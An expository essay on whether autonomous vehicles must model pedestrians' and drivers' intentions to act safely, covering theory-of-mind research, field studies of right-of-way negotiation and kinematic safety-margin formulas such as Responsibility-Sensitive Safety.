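# Must Autonomous Agents Model Other Agents' Intentions to Act Safely Among Humans?

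## What it means to model an intention, and what counts as acting safely

Driverless cars, delivery robots and other autonomous machines share streets and pavements with people, so they have to allow for what those people will do next. Human road users do this partly by guessing one another's intentions. For example, a driver who sees a man at the kerb glance over his shoulder assumes he is about to cross and slows down. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the general ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing goals, intentions and beliefs to them.

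In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) doubts the common assumption that machines working alongside people will always need a theory of mind. Very simple programs, with a few internal states and fixed rules for moving between them, can evolve to coordinate and to fight. A US defence research programme built AI coaches with something like theory of mind for search-and-rescue teams, but this ability was of little use because the teams could do well without much social reasoning. Gurney complains that researchers have worked for decades on how to model minds but have hardly studied when it is worth doing.

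Suppose an autonomous car is travelling down a street at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and a woman is standing on the pavement, 1.5 m from the edge of the strip of road the car will sweep. If she steps out at a walking speed of 1.5 m/s, she will reach the strip in one second, and the car will cover 10 m in that time. She might be about to cross, letting the car go by, or waiting for a bus and not thinking about the road at all. Her *intention* is whatever she is committed to doing next, such as crossing now or waiting. To act safely, does the car have to work out her intention, or is it enough to allow for the fact that she could step out, and for how fast she could do it?

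The answer depends on what counts as modelling a person's intention and what counts as acting safely. People who argue about the question often leave both vague.

### Theory of mind and some cheaper substitutes

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who studied chimpanzees. They defined it as imputing mental states to oneself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe the states directly, and because whoever infers them can use them to predict behaviour. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas, then let her choose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she had understood what the man wanted, but they also took seriously the possibility that she had met similar problems herself and was completing a familiar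 sequence. They thought that expectations in general come from association in highly familiar situations and from theory in novel ones.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the everyday use of theory of mind as a strategy, the *intentional stance*, in which you treat something as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it can perceive, and what it ought to want. You then predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. The woman wants to reach the shop opposite, can see the car and would rather not be hit, so you predict that she will wait. This prediction assumes that she has noticed the car and will act sensibly.

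Infants seem to need less. Gergely's *What should a robot learn from an infant?* describes an experiment in which twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched an animation of a small circle jumping over a rectangular obstacle to reach a large circle, until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. The infants looked longer at the same jump, now over empty space, than at a straight-line approach they had never seen, which indicates that the familiar movement surprised them more. A control group that had watched the jump with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing, showed no such difference.

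Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, proposed that one-year-olds relate an action, a goal and the physical constraints of the situation through one principle: actions bring about goals by the most efficient means available. None of the three has to be a mental state, since the goal is a future state of the world and the constraints are physical. Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological understanding of actions*, suggest that adults also normally predict each other this way, and consider mental states only when they have good reason to think someone's belief is false.

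That suggestion matters in the street example. A car could predict the woman from her goal, the road layout and the position of the vehicles as long as she sees the traffic as it is. Her beliefs become useful for the prediction when they are wrong, because she has not noticed the car or thinks it is stopping when it isn't. Gurney's model has a similar condition: theory of mind is of no use unless the parties know different things.

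Even mistaken beliefs may be trackable on the cheap. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, start from an analogy. Someone with no concept of a toxin can still avoid most toxic food by avoiding what smells foul, and they ask whether belief has anything like an odour. Their construction has four principles:

1. Bodily movements form units, each with a goal.
2. A person can act on an object only if she has *encountered* it, which means roughly that it has been near enough, well enough lit and not behind anything opaque.
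3. She *registers* the object at the place where she last encountered it, and her action will succeed only if the object is still there.
4. If it has moved, she acts as if it were where she registers it.

Someone who applied these principles would pass many of the false-belief tests that psychologists treat as decisive evidence of theory of mind, without ever representing a belief as a belief.

Suppose the woman at the kerb looked up three seconds ago, when the car was 40 m away, and has been reading her phone since. The car is now 10 m away, but she still registers it at 40 m. Software could work that out from the direction of her head and the sight lines, and could predict that she may step out as though there were room. Registration is a crude proxy for belief, since pedestrians know that cars keep moving. It also relates a person to an object, so it cannot represent mistakes about which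 object is which. If one driverless taxi has just stopped for her, and she mistakes the next identical taxi for the same one, she will expect it to stop. A system that tracked only what she had registered about each taxi would miss this expectation.

### Five depths of modelling

Machines can likewise differ in how much they represent about a person. The table sorts the possibilities into five depths and applies each to the woman at the kerb.

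| Depth | What the machine represents about her |
|---|---|
| Bounds | Only limits on what she could physically or reasonably do: she cannot reach the car's strip in less than one second |
| Motion forecast | Where she will be, with no goal or belief attached: she has stood still for four seconds, so in another second she will probably be in the same place |
| Goal inference | What she is trying to do, judged from what she has done so far: she walked straight to the kerb opposite the shop and turned to face it, so she is trying to cross |
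| Reaction model | How she will respond to the car: if it slows she will probably go, and if it holds its speed she will wait |
| Belief model | What she thinks the car has seen or will do: she thinks it has noticed her and is about to stop |

Bounds depend on a judgement about people as well as on physics. The one-second figure assumes that she walks. If she might run at 3 m/s, the car has half a second. Once a designer chooses a figure, that figure and the car's brakes and reaction time determine how fast the car may pass her, whatever she intends.

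Theory of mind begins with inferring goals, although infants can do this without attributing mental states. Engineers often infer goals by inverse planning, which works backwards from a person's movements to a goal that would make those movements sensible. Minimal theory of mind falls between inferring goals and modelling beliefs. Belief models can also be nested, for example to represent what a person thinks a car expects her to do, but this higher-order reasoning soon takes a lot of computation.

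A system can have one of the five depths without having all the shallower ones. For example, a network could learn a reaction model from recordings of how people respond to a slowing car, without representing anyone's goal.

### Reading behaviour or reading minds

Suppose a car slows whenever a woman is about to cross, and at no other time. There is an old objection, from research on animals, to concluding from this behavior that the car models her intention.

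In the mind-reading explanation, a pedestrian is facing the car with nothing in the way, so she sees it; people who see a car coming usually wait, so she will wait. A critic can remove the step about seeing and reason that people who face an oncoming car with nothing in the way usually wait, so she will wait. This version uses the same evidence and gives the same forecast without mentioning what she sees. Every attribution of a mental state has to start from something observable, so a critic can always remove it in this way.

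This is usually called the "logical problem". Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, traces its use by a group of sceptics around the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, who hold that experiments of the current kind could not show mind-reading in chimpanzees even in principle. Halina points out that both camps define mind-reading as grouping together situations that look different because the same mental state lies behind them. A chimpanzee does this if it treats a rival as not seeing the food whether the rival is facing away, has its eyes shut or has its view blocked by a screen. By the 2000s chimpanzees were passing such tests. Halina argues that what is left of the objection applies to every theoretical claim in science, including claims about electrons, which physicists accept anyway. This is because one can always try to restate a prediction based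 on something unobservable as a relation among observations alone.

This seems right as a defence of animal psychology, but it helps less in judging a *neural predictor*, a network that learns from recordings of how people moved and then forecasts where they will be. A chimpanzee has one life's experience and a limited memory, so it is implausible that it stores a separate rule for each arrangement of eyes, heads and screens. Butterfill and Apperly imagine a demon without those limits, which knows everyone's behavioural history and every regularity in it, and could predict people's behaviour without a theory of mind. A large network trained on millions of recorded tracks is much closer to that demon than any ape is.

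The methods psychologists use to get around the demon do not transfer well either. One is to ask for an explanation instead of a prediction, which requires a subject that can answer. A driving system with a language model can answer, but the answer may have little to do with how the car drives. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models which describe other people's mental states correctly do not always behave accordingly. Another method is to look for interference. Adults are slower to count the dots they can see when a figure in the picture sees a different number, and Butterfill and Apperly treat such effects as indirect evidence that people are representing the other's view. But Gurney cites later work that replaced the figure with an arrow and found the same pattern in response times.

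### Formal definitions, and a working test

Two papers from 2026 try to write down what a machine theory of mind would be. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, defines it as the problem of learning a mapping

f : A × E → M

which takes an agent from A, in an environment from E, and returns a model m of that agent. The model is itself a mapping, m : E → O, from the environment to a set of "insights" about the agent: her intention, say, or her most likely next decision, or her emotional state. In a second version f depends only on the class of agent, so that a car could hold one model for children and another for adults, and the scene enters afterwards as the input to m. In both versions f changes over time as the observer learns.

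Cuzzolin wants to distinguish this from trajectory prediction, arguing that a trajectory predictor cannot explain the behaviour it forecasts. The distinction depends on principles that Cuzzolin adds to the formula, such as that the system should form hypotheses about the other agent's mind and look for evidence to decide between them. The formula alone does not separate the two, because a likely next decision counts as an insight, and a long enough table of past regularities could supply one.

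Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, put the mental states into the equations instead. Their pedestrians are simulated, and each walk comes about in three steps:

d = h_d(π, ε_d), g = h_g(d, b, ε_g), τ = h_τ(g, ε_τ)

Here π represents the person's stable preferences, and d is the kind of thing she wants on this trip, such as food. The variable b represents her beliefs about which places are open, g is her destination, τ is the path she walks, and the ε terms are random noise. To predict what she would do if she believed something else, we change b, keep her preferences fixed, and rerun the last two steps. A model of behaviour alone, which predicts future paths directly from past ones, has no b to change. We can't use it to answer this question, even when its ordinary forecasts agree with those of a model of her mind.

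The network estimates a person's preferences and beliefs from earlier walks, then predicts the destination only from those estimates and the current path. When the experimenters edited the belief estimate so that the intended destination appeared closed, the predicted probability of going there fell, as it should. Halfway through a walk, with combinations of beliefs that were absent from training, the network picked the right destination out of 24 about 34% of the time. A comparison network that learned from the same labels, but whose predictions did not have to be based on the preference and belief estimates, was right 28% of the time.

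One of their side experiments bears more directly on how much of a person's mind a model has to represent. A version trained without beliefs predicted destinations with accuracy within one percentage point of the full model's, while a version without preferences did much worse. So predicting where someone was heading depended almost entirely on modelling their preferences. But the beliefs in this experiment were about which places are open, and the beliefs that matter at the kerb are about the car, so the result may not transfer.

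All of this was possible because the simulation includes correct labels for mental states. Recordings of real streets lack these labels, and Doering and colleagues accept that without them, we cannot tell whether a model infers mental states or has only learned a behavioural correlate.

As a working test, a designer can still check whether the predictor generalises when the same movement serves a different goal. In Cuzzolin's example, children walking along the pavement spot an ice cream van on the other side of the road. Up to that moment they have moved as they would on any other day, so a predictor that only extrapolates tracks will forecast that they carry on along the pavement. One that represents their goal should raise the chance that they cross. A network may simply have learned to associate children with ice cream vans, so the test needs attractions that were missing from its training,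 such as a street magician, a loose puppy or a friend waving from a doorway. The infants' experiment supplies the converse check, in which the designer keeps the goal the same, puts a barrier with a gap along the kerb, and sees whether the forecast moves to the gap.

Passing the test would not refute the demon, since someone could always posit a subtler regularity that also covers the new cases. This hardly matters for building a car, because a designer needs to know whether forecasts hold up in situations with no close precedent, and the test measures that directly. Passing would also be some evidence for what the psychologist Andrew Whiten calls an intervening variable, a single internal state that many different cues feed into and many different predictions draw on. The study *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes Whiten's proposal as the closest thing to one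 that both sides of the animal dispute could accept.

Researchers can also look inside a network, which they can't do with a raven. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues gave two small language models stories about characters with false beliefs, and found that they could read the character's belief and the true state of affairs separately from the models' internal activity. Pushing that activity in the corresponding direction changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks. This is better evidence that a model represents beliefs than any test score. But small changes to the test format are still known to disrupt performance, so a predictor can contain something that stands for a belief and fail to use it reliably.

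### Three standards of safety

If the car's software could correctly predict nineteen times out of twenty whether the woman was going to cross, the effect on the street's safety would depend on the standard we hold the car to.

The first standard is never hitting anyone. To meet it, the car must always be able to stop short of any place a person could reach in time, which requires only bounds on how far people can move in that time. Forecasting that a pedestrian will cross adds no safety, because the car is already going slowly enough to stop for her. Forecasting that she will wait is useful only as a reason to go faster than the bounds permit, and some of those forecasts will be wrong. Under this standard, then, modelling her intention cannot add safety and may reduce it. This holds only if the bounds are correct, even for a running child. The standard is also easiest to meet by not driving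 at all, and a car that kept strictly to the bounds would have to crawl past every busy pavement.

A weaker standard is that the car never *causes* a collision. The car may meet this standard and still hit a pedestrian who steps out against a red light, too close for braking to help. It has to allow only for what people may reasonably be expected to do, but their intentions matter because a careful driver would use them to foresee some of those actions. Most of us would blame a driver who saw children notice an ice cream van and didn't slow down, even if no child had yet left the pavement. How deeply the car has to model people then depends on what we expect of careful drivers, which surely includes inferring some goals and perhaps judging who has noticed the car.

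Operators and passengers want a car to be safe while still making progress, so it can't stop for everyone who stands near a kerb. The bounds on where a person could move are the same for a woman waiting for a bus and a woman about to cross, since both could reach the road in a second. A forecast that is right nineteen times in twenty is therefore useful here. But a car that passes two hundred people at the kerb in a day would misjudge ten of them, and the consequences depend on how it uses the forecast. If it uses the forecast only to slow down earlier than the bounds require, or to decide how long to keep waiting for someone who shows no sign of moving, a mistake causes a delay of a few seconds. If it uses the forecast to hold 10 m/s past someone it would otherwise have slowed for, the dangerous mistake is predicting that she will wait when she is about to cross.

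## Observe how people settle who goes first

To learn how much a machine would need to understand about people at a particular place, a designer can begin by watching how road users there settle who goes first.

Researchers sort what they observe into movement cues and explicit signals. A *movement cue* is information in a road user's speed, braking or position, such as a car slowing down. An *explicit signal* is an act meant mainly to communicate, such as a wave, a horn or flashed headlights. If people settle who goes first mainly by movement, a driverless car could handle much of the task using speeds and positions, which it has to measure anyway. It would also have to read gestures and find a substitute for making them if people relied mainly on explicit signals.

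### How to record an encounter

Places without traffic lights are the most useful to observe, since people there have to work out among themselves who goes first. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) covers six such places. Three were intersections, in Leeds, Athens and Munich. The others, all in Munich, were a traffic island, a zebra crossing and a stretch of road where people jaywalk. The speed limit was 50 km/h at almost every site, and drivers had priority everywhere except at the zebra crossing.

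Two observers stood near the road, but far enough away not to affect anyone's behaviour. They chose the next pedestrian who seemed likely to cross while a vehicle was approaching. One watched the pedestrian and the other watched the driver, and both said aloud what they saw so that they could reconstruct the order of events. They then filled in a form together, listing 99 possible events, such as turning the head left, stopping at the edge of the pavement or waving. At the three intersections, a third researcher asked some pedestrians, just after they had crossed, what information they had relied on.

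The same events can amount to different encounters depending on their order. If a car slows before a pedestrian steps out, the driver has probably given way. If the car slows after she steps out, she has forced the driver to react.

A camera on a nearby roof filmed the Leeds intersection during the same weeks. Madigan, Lee and Merat (2021), in *Validating a methodology for understanding pedestrian–vehicle interactions*, had two people code 50 of the encounters from the film and compared the results with the on-site forms. They measured agreement as

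agreements / (agreements + disagreements)

and set 70% as the minimum. The two video coders agreed on 81% of codes at first, and on 84% after they had written shared definitions. The video coders and the on-site observers agreed on 82%.

This sounds better than it is. The measure counts an event that neither coder ticked as an agreement, and coders leave most of a long form blank. The video coders ticked 15.5% of the available events and the on-site observers 19.4%. Two people ticking at random at those rates would agree about 71% of the time (0.155 × 0.194 for both ticking, plus 0.845 × 0.806 for neither), which already meets the minimum. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

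κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0 for coders who do no better than chance and 1 for coders who always agree. On these figures κ is roughly 0.4, which is mediocre. Anyone repeating the exercise should calculate κ, preferably separately for each kind of event.

A designer will want both on-site observers and video. The on-site observers more often recorded where people were looking and what a driver was slowing down for, probably because they could see faces. Video is better for exact timings and sequences because coders can stop and rewind it, although the rooftop camera missed part of the approach to the intersection.

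### Few gestures, many glances

Lee and colleagues made 989 observations, and in 701 of them a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same space at about the same time. In these encounters, no driver honked and two flashed their lights. Drivers gestured in about 4% of the encounters where observers had recorded their hands. About 6% of pedestrians gestured, and 89% looked towards the approaching vehicle.

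Movement varied a great deal from site to site:

| Site | Encounters | Pedestrian slowed or stopped | Vehicle slowed for the pedestrian | Vehicle stopped for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds intersection | 200 | 85% | 30% | 7% |
| Athens intersection | 211 | 56% | 17% | 9% |
| Munich intersection | 107 | 78% | 21% | 21% |
| Munich traffic island | 87 | 99% | 11% | 10% |
| Munich jaywalking site | 25 | 96% | 0% | 0% |
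| Munich zebra crossing | 71 | 66% | 73% | 55% |

The rule of priority clearly matters, since drivers slowed far more often at the zebra crossing than anywhere else. At the jaywalking site, only the pedestrians adapted. But pedestrian behavior also varied among the three intersections where drivers had legal priority. In Leeds and Athens, almost 40% of pedestrians crossed without stopping, compared with only 3% at the Munich intersection. A predictor trained on the Munich intersection would badly underestimate how many people in Leeds keep walking.

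The Leeds and Athens sites differed in too many other ways to put this down to national character. The Leeds site was next to a university, and 83% of its pedestrians were young adults, while most of those in Athens were middle-aged and 65% were men walking alone. The layout and traffic also differed. For a designer, the cause matters less than the possibility that figures from one junction won't hold at another.

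In the interviews, 144 pedestrians picked the information they had used from two lists, one about the vehicle, such as its speed, distance and braking, and one about the driver, such as a nod or eye contact. In Leeds and Athens they ticked a larger share of the vehicle list, and about half said they had used nothing from the driver. In Munich there was no clear difference, but only 14 people answered there. The score counts how many kinds of information each person used, not how much each one mattered, so a pedestrian who noticed the car's speed, distance and braking but stepped out only because the driver nodded would count as relying mainly on the vehicle. People may also be unaware of some of the information they use, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

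The counts of gestures are harder to dispute, at least for roads of this kind. But a car with two hundred such encounters a day would still meet about a dozen pedestrians who gestured. Lee and colleagues expect explicit signals to be more common on slower streets, at close range and in deadlocks, where a misunderstanding is most likely to leave everyone stuck.

### Where no rule decides

On a street in Braunschweig, Germany, an extension of the pavement narrows the road by almost 2 m. Two cars can hardly pass there at once, and drivers from both directions have equal rights, so they have to rely on *negotiated right-of-way*, which means settling who goes first by mutual adjustment where rules do not decide or people do not follow them. For *Communication Between Drivers in a Road Bottleneck Scenario* (2022), Schuler, Quante and colleagues filmed 100 encounters in which two cars crossed the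 middle within five seconds of each other. They coded speed, sideways movement, lights and gestures over the last 30 m on each side. Two people independently coded a third of the encounters, and their agreement (a kappa of 0.77) was much better than the rough figure for Leeds.

Of 838 signals, five were hand gestures, and three of those came after the cars had passed, apparently as thanks. The other 833 were movements, but that count is a little high because it includes holding a constant speed and driving straight ahead. Excluding those still leaves 367 movements.

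In 60 of the 100 encounters, the driver who arrived at the bottleneck second went first. Schuler and colleagues suspect that a side road just north of the bottleneck was the reason. Drivers may have slowed there to check for traffic from the right, and the oncoming driver could have taken this as a chance to go first. An earlier study of a different bottleneck had found that the first driver to arrive usually went first.

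In 97 encounters, at least one driver changed speed or position. The first change was usually defensive (the driver slowed or moved to the side of the road), and in 77% of cases the driver who went second made it. Most first changes happened 20 to 30 m from the bottleneck. Of the drivers who went first, 42% changed neither speed nor position, and another 21% slowed and then accelerated.

A driver who means to let someone through has to slow down anyway, so slowing down need not be an offer for the other driver to accept. Stopping from 30 km/h with gentle braking of 2 m/s² takes about 17 m, so slowing at 20 to 30 m is only a little earlier than a comfortable stop requires. Schuler and colleagues leave open whether the drivers intended their movements as signals.

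Drivers may also fail to notice that no rule settles who goes first. At a German T-junction without priority signs, three cars can arrive together so that each has to give way to another. Two must give way to the car on their right, and the third must give way because it is turning left across the path of one of the others. Observers at one junction classed 9% of the interactions between vehicles over five hours as deadlocks of this kind.

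Strelau and Deml, in *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations*, showed 140 people videos of a traffic deadlock, in which no car has the right of way, and asked one group who had it. Most answered wrongly, often giving priority to one of the cars. They mainly chose the car coming from the right, probably because they applied one of the two relevant rules and forgot the other. Their assumptions about priority influenced what they expected the other cars to do, and therefore whether they would go themselves. A driverless car that knew the law and assumed everyone else did too would expect three cautious drivers here, but one of them might be sure it was her turn.

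Even when the rule is clear, people don't always follow it. At a Braunschweig crossing without a cycle path, Leschik, Zhang and Gimm (2024) found 40 encounters in ten days of recordings, and road users granted the right of way in only 21 of them. Zhang and Theisen studied when drivers and cyclists at German intersections give up the legal priority they have when coming from the right. According to Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, cyclists were more likely than drivers to disregard the rule. Both groups were more likely to give up their priority when turning right, when arriving later, and when the other party was already close to the centre of the road. A machine could observe and use all three conditions without representing anyone's state of mind.

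### How an encounter develops

Totals over a whole encounter don't show what happens as people get closer. Pipkorn and colleagues analysed driver–pedestrian encounters in the United States with a hidden Markov model. In this statistical model, an encounter moves through a few unobserved states, each of which makes certain cues more or less likely. The analyst estimates the states from recorded sequences of movement, gaze and waving. The states are patterns of behaviour and need not correspond to anything in the participants' minds.

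Lee and Domeyer's summary of the results says that both parties exchanged cues in 60% of the encounters, usually at the beginning, and that later only one of them was still giving cues. Two-way exchange between people on the move was least common at zebra crossings and stop signs, presumably because there was less to settle. Pipkorn and colleagues counted movement and gaze as well as gestures, so the 60% is consistent with the rarity of gestures in the European study. Lee and Domeyer add that encounters tend to begin with movement cues and that explicit signals become more frequent at close range. Gestures can therefore be rare overall but still matter in the last few metres, when movement has not settled who goes first.

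Felbel and colleagues used drivers' verbal diaries to study how people anticipate lane changes on German motorways. In the editorial's summary, 45% of the cues were context, such as the spacing between vehicles, 42% were movement, and 13% were explicit signals such as indicators. These are shares of the cues drivers reported, which may not match the cues that guided them. Nobody sends contextual cues, so using them looks more like inferring a goal than reading a signal. For example, a driver closing on a slow lorry has a reason to change lanes before moving sideways, and another driver who sees this can prepare for the lane change.

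Mohammadi and colleagues observed drivers and cyclists at an unsignalised intersection in Sweden and fitted a game-theoretic model to their choices. Whether drivers gave way depended on the cyclist's speed and position, and also on whether the cyclist glanced towards the vehicle or kept pedalling. Professional drivers were less likely to give way than others.

### Avoiding a collision takes two

All of this is observational, so it can't show what would happen if people stopped paying attention to one another, but experiments with crowds can. Two streams of pedestrians walking through each other in opposite directions form lanes without anybody organising it. To test whether this depends on people anticipating one another, Murakami, Feliciani and colleagues (2021) distracted some of the walkers (*Mutual anticipation can contribute to self-organization in human crowds*). The lanes took longer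 to form. Undistracted walkers also had difficulty avoiding collisions, which suggests that two people normally share the work of getting past each other. *A cognitive framework to understand pedestrian crowd behavior based on mutual anticipation* (Murakami, 2023) reports that having people use phones as they walked also reduced the flow of the whole crowd.

Two people about to meet rely on *mutual prediction*, in which each acts on a forecast of the other and each forecast depends on the other's. Most of us have seen this fail on a pavement, when both people step to the same side and then both correct. Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, tried to produce this failure in the laboratory. They had 45 pairs walk straight at each other along a narrow taped corridor and let them dodge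 only within a zone in the middle, 20 or 80 cm long. Even then, the shuffle occurred too rarely for the researchers to calibrate their measurements, so they ran extra trials in which screens told the walkers which side to take.

A recorded path shows where a person went when she and somebody else made room for each other. If a robot learns from such recordings but doesn't make room itself, people may not end up where it predicted. To move smoothly through a crowd, a robot seems to need at least a model of how people react to it, though it could avoid hitting anyone without one if it stopped early enough.

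### What people get from each other's eyes

Driving handbooks in California and Arizona tell pedestrians to make eye contact with approaching drivers, but research is split on how much it matters. Lee and colleagues cite a field experiment on pedestrians who stare at drivers as evidence that eye contact plays a role. They also cite studies that found no major role for it or reported that pedestrians sometimes do not notice the driver.

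Their own study cannot settle this, because it did not count eye contact in the 701 encounters. The form originally had a box for "clearly made eye contact", but the researchers removed it because they could not tell with any certainty during pilot observations. The finding that explicit signals are rare therefore does not cover eye contact. In the interviews, 27% of pedestrians said they had used eye contact to show that they wanted to cross, and 27% said that the driver had returned it. Lee and colleagues suggest that eye-tracking could establish how often it happens.

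In another experiment by Murakami's group, which Sato and colleagues describe, pairs of people walked towards each other while using a phone or wearing sunglasses. Phones disrupted their coordination, but sunglasses did not, so people on foot can evidently coordinate without meeting each other's eyes. Sunglasses leave the direction of the head visible, however, so walkers could still see roughly where the other person was looking. Using a phone takes away a walker's own view of the other person and also changes how she moves, so the experiment cannot show which effect disrupted coordination.

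Other evidence suggests that looking is informative even when nobody looks back. In a virtual-reality experiment by Theisen and colleagues, pedestrians' head movements revealed sooner than their walking speed did whether they were going to cross. *Waiting and walking with strangers* describes how people leaving a place together estimated where the others planned to walk while avoiding direct eye contact and turning only halfway towards them.

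A driver can tell from a glance roughly what a pedestrian has had the chance to notice, which is the input minimal theory of mind needs. These results don't show that a driverless car has to make eye contact, though they leave open whether it helps when a pedestrian and a driver are each waiting for the other to move.

### Movement cues or intentions?

On one reading of the evidence, people in traffic mostly respond to movement and need little theory of mind. Gestures are rare, pedestrians say they rely on speed and distance, and walkers in sunglasses coordinate as well as other walkers. On this view, a driverless car needs good motion forecasts and some way to predict how people will respond when it slows or keeps going.

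The other reading is that movement is useful only because people interpret it as a sign of what someone intends. At the Leeds intersection, vehicles slowed for other traffic in 58% of encounters and for the observed pedestrian in 30%. A pedestrian who took every slowing car as an invitation to cross would often have been wrong, so she had to judge what the car was slowing for. At the Braunschweig bottleneck, a fifth of the drivers who went first had slowed down before speeding up. When Yang and colleagues tested drivers and pedestrians together in linked simulators, drivers steered towards the pedestrian when they were giving way and away when they were not. A pedestrian who judged only by whether the car was getting closer might think a driver who was giving way was not.

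The researchers' form had separate boxes for vehicles that slowed for the observed pedestrian, for other pedestrians and for traffic, so the observers also had to decide why a car had slowed before they could record it. So the figures on movement that support the first reading include human judgements about intention.

I don't think this refutes the first reading, because its defenders can add the context to the rule. The rule could be that a slowing car is stopping for the queue if there is one ahead of it, and for you if the road ahead is empty. People could learn this from experience without thinking about drivers' intentions. The dispute about chimpanzees raised the same logical problem, and counting cues more carefully will not solve it, because both readings predict the same counts.

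Separating them would require a case in which people's beliefs differ while the movements and the scene stay the same. The T-junction videos come closest. No car there had priority, but people who assumed that one did based their expectations on that assumption, which a model using only information about the cars would not capture. However, the participants were watching videos and reporting what they would do, and their mistake was about a traffic rule. It is still unclear how often pedestrians act on a mistaken belief about what a particular driver has seen or is about to do.

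These studies are also much more informative about smooth progress than about safety, because they record who slowed and who went first, and collisions are too rare to show up. Even if all 701 encounters in the European study had ended safely, the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 230, which would be unacceptable on a city street. (The upper limit at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of encounters.)

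## Set safety margins that do not depend on intentions

A designer can keep a car from hitting people without working out how people read one another's intentions. The designer sets a limit on how fast a person could move into the car's path, then programs the car to drive so that it always has a manoeuvre left that avoids her. If this works, the car never has to predict whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to cross. This method is also easier to check, because measuring how fast people walk takes far less data than showing that forecasts of who will cross are reliable.

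### A speed limit for the street

The woman stands 1.5 m from the strip of road the car will sweep, so at 1.5 m/s she reaches it in t = 1.0 s. Let v be the car's speed, d its distance from the point where she would enter the strip, r its response time and b its braking. If she steps out, the car has two ways to avoid hitting her:

- It can stop short of her if d ≥ vr + v²/(2b). The first term is the distance it covers before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance.
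- It can hold its speed and reach the point before she does if d ≤ vt.

The car needs no guess about her if at least one of these is open to it at every distance. That is the case when the stopping distance is no longer than the passing distance:

vr + v²/(2b) ≤ vt, which gives v ≤ 2b(t − r)

With a response time of 0.3 s, gentle braking at 4 m/s² allows speeds up to 5.6 m/s (20 km/h), and full braking at 8 m/s² allows speeds up to 11.2 m/s (40 km/h).

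The car in the example is travelling at 10 m/s. If it brakes gently, it needs 15.5 m to stop, and it can get past her only if it is within 10 m. Between those distances it can do neither, so safety would depend on what she does. If the car is prepared to brake fully, it can stop in 9.25 m, so at any distance it can either stop in time or get past her.

This is the best argument for margins. The car doesn't have to brake hard for everybody at a kerb, only for the few who actually step out, and in the meantime it can travel at an ordinary town speed. The result is sensitive to where people stand and how fast they might move, though:

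| The person | Time to reach the car's path | Limit with gentle braking | Limit with full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks from 3 m away | 2.0 s | 49 km/h | 98 km/h |
| Walks from 1.5 m away | 1.0 s | 20 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Runs (3 m/s) from 1.5 m away | 0.5 s | 6 km/h | 12 km/h |
| Walks from 0.5 m away | 0.33 s | 1 km/h | 2 km/h |

No speed is low enough to rule out hitting someone who could reach the car's path within its response time. This applies to anyone who is less than 0.45 m from the path if walking, or less than 0.9 m if running. On a street with a narrow pavement, the car has to move over or drive very slowly.

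The formula also leaves out the length of the car. It treats the car as past her once the front bumper is past, but she could still walk into its side. To clear her completely, the car has to travel a further distance L, its own length, before she arrives, so the condition becomes vr + v²/(2b) ≤ vt − L. With the woman 1.5 m away and full braking, no speed satisfies this condition if the car is longer than about 2 m. At every speed there is some distance at which a normal car can neither stop short of her nor get entirely out of her way. Walking into the side of a car is probably less dangerous than being in front of it, and a car directly ahead of her is hard to overlook, but a designer who relies on that is making assumptions about her attention.

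A stricter designer could require the car to have stopped, wherever it is, by the time she reaches the strip, so that she could bump into it only when it was stationary. The car stops r + v/b seconds after she sets off, so the limit becomes v ≤ b(t − r). This is half the earlier limit, or 20 km/h with full braking and 10 km/h with gentle braking.

Both limits depend on a dry road, sensors that detect her first step, and a following driver who keeps a proper distance. They also apply only to people the car can detect.

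### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known version of this approach for road traffic is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Under RSS, a car should never cause a collision, and it must also make up for other people's mistakes where it can do so without causing another accident. RSS does not require the car to avoid every collision, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if another car swerves into it.

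Part of their case for it is statistical. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once per million hours of driving. Showing by driving alone that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after any change to the planning software. If they can instead prove that a rule is safe, they don't need to drive those miles, provided the proof's assumptions are true.

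The simplest rule is the one for following another car. The rear car, at speed v_r, must keep at least this distance from the front car, at speed v_f:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the distance is zero. ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as b_max while the rear car accelerates at a_accel for its whole response time, then brakes at b_min or harder. The last term is the distance the front car travels before it stops, and the other terms give the distance the rear car travels.

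Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a_accel = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The first three terms are 5, 0.25 and 15.1 m, and the fourth subtracts 6.25 m, so the rear car must stay 14.1 m back. If the designer assumes that the front car will never brake harder than 6 m/s², the distance falls to 12.0 m. If instead the rear car is ready to brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls to 6.6 m.

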